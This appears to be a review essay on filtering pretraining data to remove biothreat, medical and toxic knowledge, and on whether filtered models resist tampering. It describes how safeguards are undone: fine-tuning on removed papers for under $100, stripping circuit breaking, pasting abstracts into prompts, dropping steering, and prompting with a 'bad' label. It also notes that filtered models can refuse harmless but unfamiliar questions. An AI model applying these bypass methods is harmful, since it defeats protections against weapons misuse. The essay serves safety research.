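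Even the lightest filter, which removed under 1% of documents in the main stage, lowered the model's above-chance score by 28% on the robust questions and 61% on the cloze test, leaving raw scores of 38.0% and 29.4%. A developer who worries about discarding harmless text could reasonably choose this filter.

### The cost to ordinary biology

Scores on the general benchmarks changed little. PIQA tests common sense about physical objects, HellaSwag tests choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage. The model trained with the weak filter averages 1.8 points higher than the unfiltered model across the four benchmarks, but almost all of that difference comes from LAMBADA, where these models' scores are erratic. The unfiltered model scored 63% on LAMBADA before annealing and 47% afterwards. Without LAMBADA, the averages are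 59.0% for the unfiltered model, 59.2% with the weak filter and 58.3% with the strong one.

O'Brien and colleagues claim only that filtering did not harm capabilities unrelated to biology. They tested high-school and college biology separately from the rest of MMLU and show the results in a bar chart, without listing the scores. They describe filtering's effects on general knowledge as minor and similar to those of circuit breaking.

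The overall MMLU scores can't confirm this. High-school and college biology are two of its 57 subjects, so if every subject counts equally, a fall of 10 points in both would lower the total by only 0.35 points. The weak filter's total fell by 0.1 points. If only the biology scores changed, each fell by about three points, but a small gain in law or history could have offset a larger loss in biology.

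With the strong filter, the total MMLU score fell by 1.7 points. Even a 20-point fall in each of the four biology-related subjects would explain only 1.4 points of that. Either the filter also slightly lowered scores outside biology, or the two training runs differed by chance.

The team left the other two biology-related subjects, virology and medical genetics, out of the biology score because they overlap with WMDP. This makes sense for testing whether a filter is well targeted, but nobody measured what a virology student would lose. The filter also removed medical text with no obvious connection to weapons. A small random sample of documents discarded by the weak filter includes a review of infections as a possible cause of Crohn's disease, a study of blood cells from hepatitis B patients, and a Wikipedia article on combining antibiotics. A doctor using the model might notice the loss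 of such material, even though a school biology exam would probably not reveal it.

### Filtering and circuit breaking under attack

Before any tampering, circuit breaking was at least as good as filtering. Circuit breaking combined with adversarial training removed 87% of the above-chance score on the robust questions, compared with 50% for the better of the two filters, and it tied with the strong filter on the cloze test. Circuit breaking alone did more damage to general ability, lowering the HellaSwag score by five points. Based on these scores, a company that keeps its weights private would have little reason to pretrain a new model, because it can apply circuit breaking to a model it already has.

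The team also attacked the models through the prompt. The filtered models revealed more dangerous knowledge than the circuit-broken ones when the prompt included 16 sample questions with answers, but resisted better on average when it included an optimized string of characters instead. Disturbing the models' activations directly raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test. The researchers suspect that this mostly brought out tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

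Filtering held up clearly better than circuit breaking under fine-tuning. The team first fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as an honest user might. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, even though the articles weren't chosen for their biology, while the filtered models' WMDP scores didn't change. Similarly, training image models on Pokémon pictures had brought back erased nudity. A circuit-broken model still contains the knowledge, and only a small set of added weights disrupts it, so almost any further training can make those weights less effective. Fine-tuning has much less knowledge to recover in a filtered model.

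The hostile attack trained the models on the biology papers that accompany WMDP, which include the sources of its questions. O'Brien and colleagues went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps, and repeated the attack four times with two fine-tuning methods. The longest attack in the earlier studies they surveyed ran for 3,000 steps, and most were much shorter. They write that the circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level "after only a minor amount of tampering". The filtered models also improved, but were still noticeably worse than the unfiltered one at the end.

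O'Brien and colleagues call this tamper resistance rather than robustness because they expect that enough good data would defeat any filter. Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, made a stronger claim in a University of Oxford announcement, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The team's results contradict this, because further training did raise the scores.

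In one respect the attack was harder to withstand than a real one might be, because the attackers trained the model on the papers on which the WMDP test was based. For the conference version of their paper, O'Brien and colleagues instead used the 80,000 removed documents that their classifier had scored highest. For the same number of tokens, these documents restored less performance than the WMDP papers did, especially on the cloze test. The researchers add that an attacker with everything the filter had removed would probably do better.

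In another respect, the test was too weak a check on the filter, because the researchers chose and tuned the attacks themselves and say that other methods would probably extract more.

### What it costs to undo the filter

Maiwald and colleagues later estimated that the attack costs less than $100. They started from the roughly 17 hours on two H200 processors that O'Brien and colleagues had reported. Maiwald and colleagues take this time to cover all four runs, which makes about 34 processor-hours, or 8.5 per run. They allow 10 processor-hours for a run that changes all the weights, which costs $50 at $5 per processor-hour.

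The pretraining figures support this estimate. Each model needed 15,632 processor-hours for 550 billion tokens, so at the same speed 305 million tokens would take

15,632 × (0.305 / 550) ≈ 8.7 hours.

An attacker therefore needs less than a thousandth of the computing that went into the model.

However, Maiwald and colleagues assume that 305 million tokens are enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models were still behind at that point. By that finding, spending $50 would recover only part of the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this offers little reassurance, because anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more at very little extra expense. Nobody has shown how much more a longer attack would recover. O'Brien and colleagues had already used every paper twice, and repeating the same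 text usually teaches a model less each time.

The cost of the attack then depends mainly on collecting the text. Based on what WMDP cost to make, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a comparable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. That estimate may be too high for the kind of knowledge they tested, because the WMDP figure includes writing exam questions and covers subjects other than biology, and the biology papers came from PubMed, which is public. It may be too low for truly dangerous knowledge, because much of it is harder to find and an attacker would need expertise to recognize it. The researchers say it is not well understood how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the success of the attack.

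One person who restored a language model's missing knowledge could also upload the model for everyone else to use, as users of image generators routinely do with their fine-tuned models. So the filter is most useful against people who act alone with little data, and before anyone shares a restored version.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because the model can use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of the WMDP papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models scored close to chance. With the right abstract in the prompt, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a small gap may remain because models answer best when they can combine information in the prompt with knowledge from training.

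Circuit breaking helps when the prompt supplies dangerous information, because it is triggered by the subject regardless of where the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. The two methods also complement each other against prompts that include sample questions, where filtering alone was weaker.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking can reduce general capabilities, depending on the version. EleutherAI reports that the strong filter with plain circuit breaking brought the robust multiple-choice score to 25.0%, but MMLU fell to 39.5% and HellaSwag to 48.0%. HellaSwag has nothing to do with biology, so its drop of almost eight points is an unintended loss of capability. The weak filter with circuit breaking and adversarial training seems to be a much better tradeoff, scoring 30.0% on the robust questions and 23.9%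 on the cloze test, with 43.5% on MMLU and no loss on HellaSwag.

Every defence the researchers tried failed when they fine-tuned a model on the hostile text and then also supplied the abstract. This matters less for a company that keeps its weights private, since outsiders can usually only write prompts. It is a serious gap for an open-weight model, because fine-tuning can remove the circuit breaking and anyone can paste in a paper.

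O'Brien and colleagues argue that the harm from supplied facts is limited, because a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. This is convincing for their test, in which each answer was stated in a short abstract. It is less convincing for someone who can find papers but can't understand them or needs to combine several. A model might help such a person a lot, and the test doesn't measure that help. Models that search the web also remove some of the work of finding the paper.

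### A failed attempt to teach false facts

If ignorance makes a model harder to misuse, false beliefs might make it harder still, since an attacker would have to correct them first. Researchers at Anthropic had already changed a model's beliefs by training it on invented documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried the same method on beliefs about dangerous biology.

The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP papers in two ways. The subtle version changed names, numbers and technical terms to wrong ones that would look plausible to a layperson. The crude version replaced the real content with high-school cell biology. One sample passage from it attributes anthrax, a bacterial disease, to a "mitochondrial virus". The researchers then mixed these documents into the annealing data for models trained with the strong filter.

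Adding misinformation to the filtered training data did not work. The misinformed models learned slightly more slowly on multiple-choice questions during the hostile fine-tuning. On the other tests they did no better than models with the filter alone, and their WMDP scores often went up.

The researchers had not expected training on false biology to raise scores on a biology exam. They suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with the vocabulary, which helped them pick likely answers without having learned the facts. They also think that rewriting each paper separately was a mistake, because the errors were inconsistent across papers. Contradictory accounts of a virus don't teach a model any one false claim. Consistent false information might work better, but someone would have to design it, and the model would also give wrong answers to harmless questions about the same virus.

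### What exam scores reveal about misuse

Both teams used WMDP, a multiple-choice exam, to measure danger, but it is only a loose measure. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that real misuse may also require abilities such as using software tools or interpreting images. Growing a virus also takes much more than knowing which one has a certain property. A person trying to do so would probably need help when an experiment went wrong, and a multiple-choice exam doesn't test whether a model can give that help.

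A low score is still somewhat informative, because a model that lacks the basic facts will probably give bad advice on the steps that depend on them, unless someone supplies the facts. But a 10-point drop on an exam doesn't correspond to any particular drop in risk. If a plan depends on 20 facts and the model lacks half of them, the plan might fail, or the attacker might look up the missing facts in an afternoon.

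The exam probably also overstates how well the filters in O'Brien and colleagues' study work. The team took the blocklist terms from WMDP papers and trained the classifier on those papers, and the exam questions come from the same collection. A filter built from an exam's sources should be especially good at lowering scores on that exam. More of the dangerous knowledge that WMDP omits, whether by oversight or on purpose, might get through the filter, and these scores would not show it. A second exam, written by different experts from different papers, would be a simple check.

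The models are too weak for researchers to learn much about misuse directly from them. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model scored 43%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size with far more training, scored 65%. Later experiments suggest that filtering has a larger effect on larger models, which would help, but larger models can also infer more of what the filter removed. In a more direct test, people without training in biology would plan or troubleshoot a harmless laboratory task, some with a filtered model and some with an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues' models can't yet be used in such a test because nobody has fine-tuned them to follow instructions, and their output is often repetitive.

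## Removing medical text token by token in models of increasing size

O'Brien and colleagues discarded a whole document if any part of it scored above their threshold. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to test whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models, and token filtering did less damage to biology for the same loss of medicine. Their most quoted figure is a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning medicine, but this does not measure how dangerous a model is, and a little retraining undoes much of the slowdown.

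### Why a token can be a better unit than a document

Medical text is scattered across the web. The models were trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. According to the team's classifier, only about 23% of those pages contain no medical tokens, while in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens are medical. The remaining 40% contain a little medical text, like a page on hydroponic farming that mentions salmonella. A document filter must either keep that whole page or discard the text about farming along with the mention of salmonella. It also removes useful text from pages it is right to flag. The team's document classifier flagged 18% of pages, but only half of the tokens on them were medical.

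Models can learn from the leftover snippets. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English pages.

The definition of medicine used for filtering covers symptoms, treatments, drugs, medical devices, human physiology, infectious disease and neurology. It leaves out psychiatry, public health, pregnancy and health policy, so the filtered models still trained on a good deal of text about health.

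### From the features of a large model to a small classifier

Document labels don't show which words are medical, so the team used a sparse autoencoder to get token labels. This is a network that splits a language model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active on any one token. Many features correspond to a recognizable topic. The team used an existing autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a description of each feature, and Claude Sonnet 4 classified each description as medical or not. After the team discarded features with unreliable descriptions, about 600 medical features remained.

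The method first labels a token as medical if at least two of these features are unusually active on it (four standard deviations above average). Requiring two features helps prevent errors from vague ones, such as a general health feature that also responds to biochemistry. The method then extends the label to adjacent tokens on which any medical feature is active at all, and repeats this step until no more tokens qualify.

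Take the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter while it rained", with invented activations:

| Word | Medical features active | Unusually active | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | Not medical |
| nurse | 2 | 1 | Medical in the third round |
| inserted | 1 | 0 | Medical in the second round |
| the | 1 | 0 | Medical in the first round |
| catheter | 4 | 3 | Medical at once |
| while | 0 | 0 | Not medical |
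| it | 0 | 0 | Not medical |
| rained | 0 | 0 | Not medical |

Only "catheter" passes the strict test. The label then spreads left one word at a time and stops at the first "The", where no medical feature is active, so it covers the whole phrase "nurse inserted the catheter".

Running a model with nine billion parameters over the whole dataset would have taken too much compute, so the team used these labels only to train a smaller classifier, on 8.2 million tokens. The classifier combines two language models of 224 million parameters each, one reading left to right and the other right to left. A linear formula turns their activations into a probability that the token is medical. Reading in both directions helps because a word like "virus" can refer to an infection or a computer program, and the words that show which is meant may come later in the sentence.

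On web pages held out from training, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for one built on ModernBERT. A pair of models with 61 million parameters each reached 0.88, while a single small model trained on the same educational pages reached 0.83. Adding medical papers to the training text did not raise the pair's score on the held-out web pages. These scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

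Rathi and Radford say that running the classifier takes a small fraction of pretraining compute. As a rule of thumb, scoring a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes about six. For the largest model, that gives

(2 × 448 million) / (6 × 1,816 million) ≈ 8%,

not counting the classifier's own training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the share would be about 0.15%.

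### Masking and removal

The team tried two ways of filtering a token. In loss masking, the network still receives the medical words as input, but its predictions of them don't count toward the loss. In the example, training doesn't teach the network to predict "catheter", but it does teach it to predict "while" from everything before it, so the network may still learn something about catheters.

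Removal also masks the loss, but first replaces each medical token with a placeholder. The network then trains on "The", four placeholders and "while it rained". It can't learn about catheters from this sentence, but it has less context for predicting the remaining words.

To compare token and document filtering, the team trained models of 521 million parameters with each filter, varying the share of all tokens removed from 3% to 50%. At any given medical loss, the token-filtered models had a lower biology loss, so they kept more of the useful ability for the same reduction in the harmful one.

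Glarou and Jaggi repeated the medical set-up with models of up to 1.03 billion parameters, and their results favor token removal less clearly. They measured task loss, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer to an exam question. In their largest models, document filtering raised task loss by 1.27 in medicine and 0.44 in biology, while token removal raised it by 3.04 and 1.01. With both methods, the increase in medicine was about three times the increase in biology, so token removal took away more of each subject without being more selective. They didn't set the two filters to remove equal amounts of medicine, so this isn't a direct test of the trade-off curve, but it suggests that the advantage of token removal could depend on how one measures it.

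### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford calculated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss as each filtered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal had used over 7,000 times as much compute as an unfiltered model would need, and the model trained with document filtering had used about 30 times as much. Both ratios were lower for smaller models.

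The 7,000-fold difference in compute is easier to picture as a difference in model size. The team trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, and a 7,000-fold difference in compute corresponds to about an 84-fold difference in parameters. The largest token-filtered model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, therefore predicts medical articles about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The largest document-filtered model does about as well as an unfiltered model with about 330 million.

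The 7,000-fold slowdown is probably less exact than it looks. The smallest model in the comparison has 61 million parameters, small enough to measure slowdowns of up to about 890-fold. Unless the team also used a smaller unfiltered model, they must have extrapolated the curve for unfiltered models below that size.

The figure is also large partly because loss falls so slowly as compute increases. Suppose that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, an exponent chosen for illustration. The two slowdowns then correspond to these increases in loss:

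7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56 and 30^0.05 ≈ 1.19.

One slowdown is over 200 times the other, but the losses differ by only about 31%.

These results don't measure how dangerous a model is. Medical loss is an average over every token in an article, and most of those tokens would be no use to an attacker. The filter also acts on this loss directly. A model that was never trained to produce the word "catheter" will give it a low probability even if it has learned from context what a catheter is, so the team also used exams. An attacker who has a filtered model only has to fine-tune it, not repeat its pretraining 7,000 times over.

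In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it roughly ten times less effective than filtering from the start. Rathi and Radford therefore suggest that a developer could filter from the start, release that model to the public, and then train a private copy on the missing text for trusted users, without pretraining again from scratch.

### Medical exams and questions from patients

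The team trained the 1.8-billion-parameter models to answer multiple-choice questions, then tested them on the Indian medical school entrance exam and the United States medical licensing exam. The filtered models scored close to chance on both. Token filtering lowered scores more than document filtering did on the American exam and on the medical subjects in MMLU. Scores in other sciences and in the humanities didn't fall. The team reports in the text of the paper that it saw no noticeable loss in any subject it wanted to keep, but says in a caption that token filtering slightly reduced biology scores. Some loss in biology is plausible because the subject borders on medicine, though the paper shows it only in a chart.

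The chat versions of the models also answered common health questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. According to the paper's text, token filtering made answers ten times less likely to be correct and four times less likely to be relevant or coherent. The caption for the same results gives up to 20 times and three times, respectively. The drop is large either way, and the test was lenient because an answer could count as correct without addressing the question.

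In the sample answers, the unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food when asked how adults get botulism. The model trained with loss masking attributed it to bullying, peer pressure and social media, and the one trained with removal described a problem with cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models gave answers about low temperatures. An expert would notice these mistakes, but a patient might be misled by less obvious ones, such as the document-filtered model's fluent description of a diabetic eye disease as a rare genetic disorder of the pancreas. A developer who filters out a subject therefore has a reason to train the model to decline questions about it.

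### How quickly fine-tuning restores the loss

To test durability, the team fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles until its medical loss matched the unfiltered model's. They compared the filters with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's activations on unwanted text. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering required 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as RMU, loss masking three times as many, and token removal 13 times as many. With every method, larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute, but the decline was steepest for RMU.

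RMU looked by far the strongest before the attack. Its medical loss started at 10.73, about three times that of token removal. Random guessing among the roughly 100,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of about 11.5, so the RMU model predicted medical text hardly better than chance. A model that lacked only medical knowledge would still predict common words and normal grammar. The RMU model's loss then dropped steeply within a few steps of fine-tuning, as one would expect if the method had disrupted the model's knowledge without removing it.

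Token removal had a smaller advantage over document filtering when Glarou and Jaggi repeated the experiment. Models trained with token removal needed 1.26 times as much fine-tuning as those trained with document filtering at 113 million parameters, and 2.16 times as much at 1.03 billion. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a ratio of almost nine at 1.8 billion. The larger model may account for some of the difference, but the two teams also used different classifiers and training algorithms. Glarou and Jaggi found that RMU increased the fine-tuning needed by 34% to 47%, but they applied it to a model already trained on filtered data, so their RMU results aren't comparable with Rathi and Radford's either.

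All of these barriers are tiny in absolute terms. In the repeat, at 1.03 billion parameters, token removal took about 230,000 tokens of fine-tuning to undo, and document filtering took about 100,000. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so that is about six steps for token removal and two or three for document filtering. Ratios between such small counts are rough, even when averaged over three runs.

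The token counts also help explain why larger models seem easier to restore. Undoing document filtering took between 100,000 and 130,000 tokens at every size, while the amount of pretraining data grew ninefold. As a share of pretraining tokens, the number needed fell mainly because the pretraining total rose. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share increased with size in protein models, but they had pretrained every size on the same number of tokens.

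However, matching the loss on medical articles does not restore medical knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi tested their models on exam questions once the loss on articles had caught up. In the models with 521 million parameters, document filtering had initially raised medical task loss by 1.37, and this gap grew to 1.54 after fine-tuning. With token removal, the gap narrowed only from 2.64 to 2.34. The models had apparently learned the style and vocabulary of the articles but few of the facts that the exams ask for. Part of the remaining gap may have another cause, since fine-tuning also made the models worse at questions on unrelated subjects. Still, this partly reconciles these results with those of O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models were still behind on exam questions after 300 million tokens.

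### Teaching a model to refuse what it never learned

A developer may want a filtered model to decline questions about the missing subject rather than invent answers. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest chat models to refuse health questions and to answer ordinary questions from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then tested the models on new questions of both kinds, and repeated the training three times.

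The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. That doubling means the unfiltered model refused at most half of the health questions, so it was a weak baseline. Loss masking led to slightly fewer correct refusals than no filtering. Document filtering gave the worst result, because that model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. That method did somewhat better when the team trained the models to produce a single refusal symbol instead of a sentence.

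Studies of toxic language have found instead that models trained on less of it are harder to control. Rathi and Radford don't think the results conflict, because a model trained without medical text only has to detect that the words in the question are unfamiliar. They support this with the finding that a simple classifier could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well from the filtered models' activations as from the unfiltered model's, and that the difference shrank as models grew.

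The same explanation implies a limit, which the team also tested. The classifier did much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease when it used the activations of token-filtered models, because both subjects are unfamiliar to those models. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would have trouble teaching it to discuss strokes and refuse questions about viruses. That is a serious drawback for dual-use subjects, where the developer usually wants the model to answer some questions and refuse others.

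The experiment also does not test the harmless questions that a filtered model seems most likely to refuse. Alpaca consists of general requests, and the team removed the medical ones. If the model refuses whatever is unfamiliar, it might also refuse questions about cell biology, or about an obscure subject unrelated to medicine.

### How much bad labels matter

To see how sensitive the filter is to mistakes, the team flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability a and each label flips with probability r, the new error rate is

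1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

For a classifier with an accuracy of 0.89, flipping one label in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. The first few added errors sharply reduced the slowdown in learning medicine, and further errors had little additional effect. A slightly worse classifier can therefore make a good filter much less effective.

Lowering the threshold partly compensates for a weak classifier. The classifier then catches nearly all medical tokens but also removes much harmless text, though a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In the experiments, which used models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter filtering still made the models worse at everything. Glarou and Jaggi accepted the same tradeoff for their document filter. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the filter would have missed 15% of medical documents, so they lowered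 the threshold until it caught 99%. More than half of the documents it then removed were not medical.

Token classifiers also worked well with crude training labels. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole sentence or document, the resulting filters were only slightly worse. In another test, a classifier based on a model with 13 million parameters labeled the training data for a much larger classifier. The larger token classifier was more accurate than the small one that supplied its labels, while the larger document classifier was less accurate.

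These results are encouraging for subjects that are hard to label. But randomly flipping labels spreads errors evenly across medicine, whereas real classifiers make systematic errors. A filter could have an excellent average score and still miss nearly everything about one family of toxins, leaving that subject in the training data.

### From 1.8 billion parameters to the largest models

Other teams have found the same trend in somewhat larger models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) compares filtered and unfiltered language models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The gap between them widened with size on the removed subjects and stayed small on the others. Maiwald and colleagues saw the effect grow with size in protein models of up to 3 billion parameters. The trend is therefore unlikely to be specific to medicine or to one team's methods, but the leading models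 are much larger than any of these.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses, or from a handful supplied by a search tool. The number of missed examples also grows with the dataset. Their largest model trained on about 36 billion tokens. With 15 trillion tokens, a filter with the same miss rate would let through roughly 400 times as much unwanted text, and the model would learn more from each example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists a related open question: whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved as harmless.

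Labels could also become a problem, because the models that supplied them in this experiment were far more capable than the models the team was training. A developer pretraining the world's most capable model would have to rely on weaker models to label its data. Token classifiers have worked with weak teachers, which offers some hope, but the test of this also used medicine, which is fairly easy to recognize.

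Medicine is also a far broader target than weapons knowledge. Removing it takes out much of the knowledge that connects one medical fact to another, which may be why the filtered models did so badly. A filter for a few dangerous techniques would leave nearly all of the surrounding biology and chemistry in place, and a large model might infer some of the missing steps from them. Testing this would require a narrower forget domain and models that are good enough at the surrounding science to attempt the inference.

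## Removing toxic text and the model's later behaviour

Removing toxic text (mostly insults, threats and obscenity) is an attempt to change how a model tends to behave, since being insulting, unlike giving useful advice on viruses, takes very few facts. Models trained on less abuse produce less of it, but they are also worse at recognising it, and some experiments suggest that they are harder to correct afterwards. Several teams now keep the harmful text but rewrite or label it.

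### What toxicity filters did to older models

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters on different selections of data. In one set of experiments, they removed documents that Perspective API scored above a toxicity threshold and trained every model for the same number of steps. They measured how often each model continued a prompt with toxic text, how well it recognised toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples, and how well it answered questions on unrelated subjects. The table shows the changes from the unfiltered model for C4.

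| Data removed | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most toxic 2.3% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic 5.1% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic 14.2% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Most toxic 24.2% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic 39.2% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic 7.8% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but removed well over a third of the data. With harmless prompts, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 41.8% to 19.8%. Both the filter and the test used Perspective to score toxicity, so the filter removed the same kind of text that the test measured. A different measure of toxicity might have shown a smaller improvement.

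Most of the loss in recognition occurred on DynaHate, a dataset designed to fool hate-speech detectors. With the strictest filter, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on the hardest part of DynaHate, but only from 91.1 to 90.2 on Toxigen, which covers subtle prejudice against minorities. The loss would matter to a developer building a moderation tool, because fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up for it.

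Longpre and colleagues suggest that question answering may have suffered because the models had less data, but that can't be the whole explanation, since removing the least toxic 7.8% improved it. In C4, the documents that Perspective scored as highly toxic were about 2.5 times as long as average. In the Pile, another large dataset, books had both the most profanity and some of the best writing. A toxicity filter therefore removes a good deal of fiction and other long prose, as well as the text about social groups that earlier studies found missing.

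### Adding 4chan on purpose

These results describe models straight after pretraining, but developers now nearly always train a model further before release. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether toxic pretraining data might make a model easier to correct during that later training. They trained a one-billion-parameter model, Olmo-1B, on C4 and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five points and kept the amount of C4 constant, so every version had the same amount of clean text. The training sets ranged from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and the team trained each version twice.

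The main correction the researchers tested was inference-time intervention, a form of steering. In each attention head, a small component that passes information between tokens, they looked for directions in the activations that separate toxic from harmless text. While the model wrote, they pushed the activations of the 30 most informative heads away from the toxic side. Pushing harder removes more toxicity but also makes the model worse at ordinary language, as measured by a higher loss on web text. Toxicity scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

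| Training data | Steering | Toxicity on Toxigen prompts | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss on web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
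| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it had both lower toxicity and lower loss than the clean model with medium steering, which is a better trade-off. The advantage was less consistent at higher strengths. The 4chan model with medium steering was less toxic than the clean model with strong steering on Toxigen prompts, but slightly more toxic on the other set. The most striking figure, 2.6, comes from a model damaged by a rise in loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.84.

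Other corrections also worked better after training on 4chan, though by very different amounts. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, toxicity on Toxigen prompts was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model trained with 10% 4chan data. After ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the scores were nearly the same, at 39.3 and 37.6. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data, of the shares tested, and rose again at higher shares.

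The team also attacked the models with optimized strings of characters. With strong steering, 46% of 200 attacks succeeded on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% 4chan model. The difference could be due to chance, since its standard error is about five points. The strongly steered 4chan model was also much worse at predicting text, so some attacks may have failed because it couldn't write a coherent harmful answer.

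### Whether a clearer concept of toxicity explains it

Li and colleagues think that a model trained on more toxic text forms a more separate internal representation of toxicity. A network has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. If v_i is the direction for concept i, with length 1, they define its entanglement as

E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j.

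This is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it matches one of them or its exact opposite. Suppose a model has seen little abuse and represents it in almost the same direction as slang. Steering the model away from abuse would also steer it away from slang, making it worse at ordinary conversation.

The researchers tested this in a tiny network that had to fit 12 artificial concepts into four dimensions. When one group of concepts was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high. As they added more examples of that group, its entanglement fell toward the average for the others, about 0.8.

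The evidence from Olmo-1B is less direct. The team trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, on each attention head to detect toxic text. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. The difference is unlikely to be chance, and the 4chan model also had more heads with high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the best 30. But the explanation depends on how much the toxicity direction overlaps with slang or anything else, and probe accuracy measures only how easily toxicity can be detected.

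The explanation also doesn't apply to subjects with a distinctive vocabulary, such as medicine, because Rathi and Radford could still teach models to refuse medical questions after removing medical tokens from the models' training data.

Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out steering, just as they can remove Stable Diffusion's checker, and would then have a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean data. DPO, unlike steering, changes the weights, but Li and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would reverse its effect. Their recipe therefore suits a company that keeps its weights private.

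### Labelling sentences as good or bad

An earlier method, called conditional training, keeps toxic text in the training data but limits how freely the model imitates it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to score every sentence and put a "good" or "bad" label in front of it. The model learned to predict the labels along with the text. To get polite output, the user starts the prompt with the "good" label. The model can still learn grammar and facts from the sentences labelled "bad".

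In models with 124 million parameters, conditional training reduced the average toxicity score by 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The team also tried to prevent models from revealing personal information and from writing badly formatted code. Filtering ranked first or second at reducing the unwanted output on all three tasks, but on two of them it reduced general ability more than any other method, while conditional training largely preserved it.

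Labels worked less well when they were added late in training. The team took models that had completed half or nine tenths of their training without labels and added labels for the rest. Neither group matched the models trained with labels throughout, and the later start was worse.

Even the best models had limited protection. When another language model searched for prompts that would provoke abuse, their toxicity was still rising after ten rounds. Labels also add a weakness, since someone with the weights could presumably elicit toxic text by starting a prompt with "bad".

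### Rewriting harmful pages and teaching refusal

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined labels with several other changes to the data. They scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 and had a Llama model rewrite harmful pages so that they explained the harm. One page offers a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history. The team turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and gives a reason, then turned those conversations into essays on ethics.

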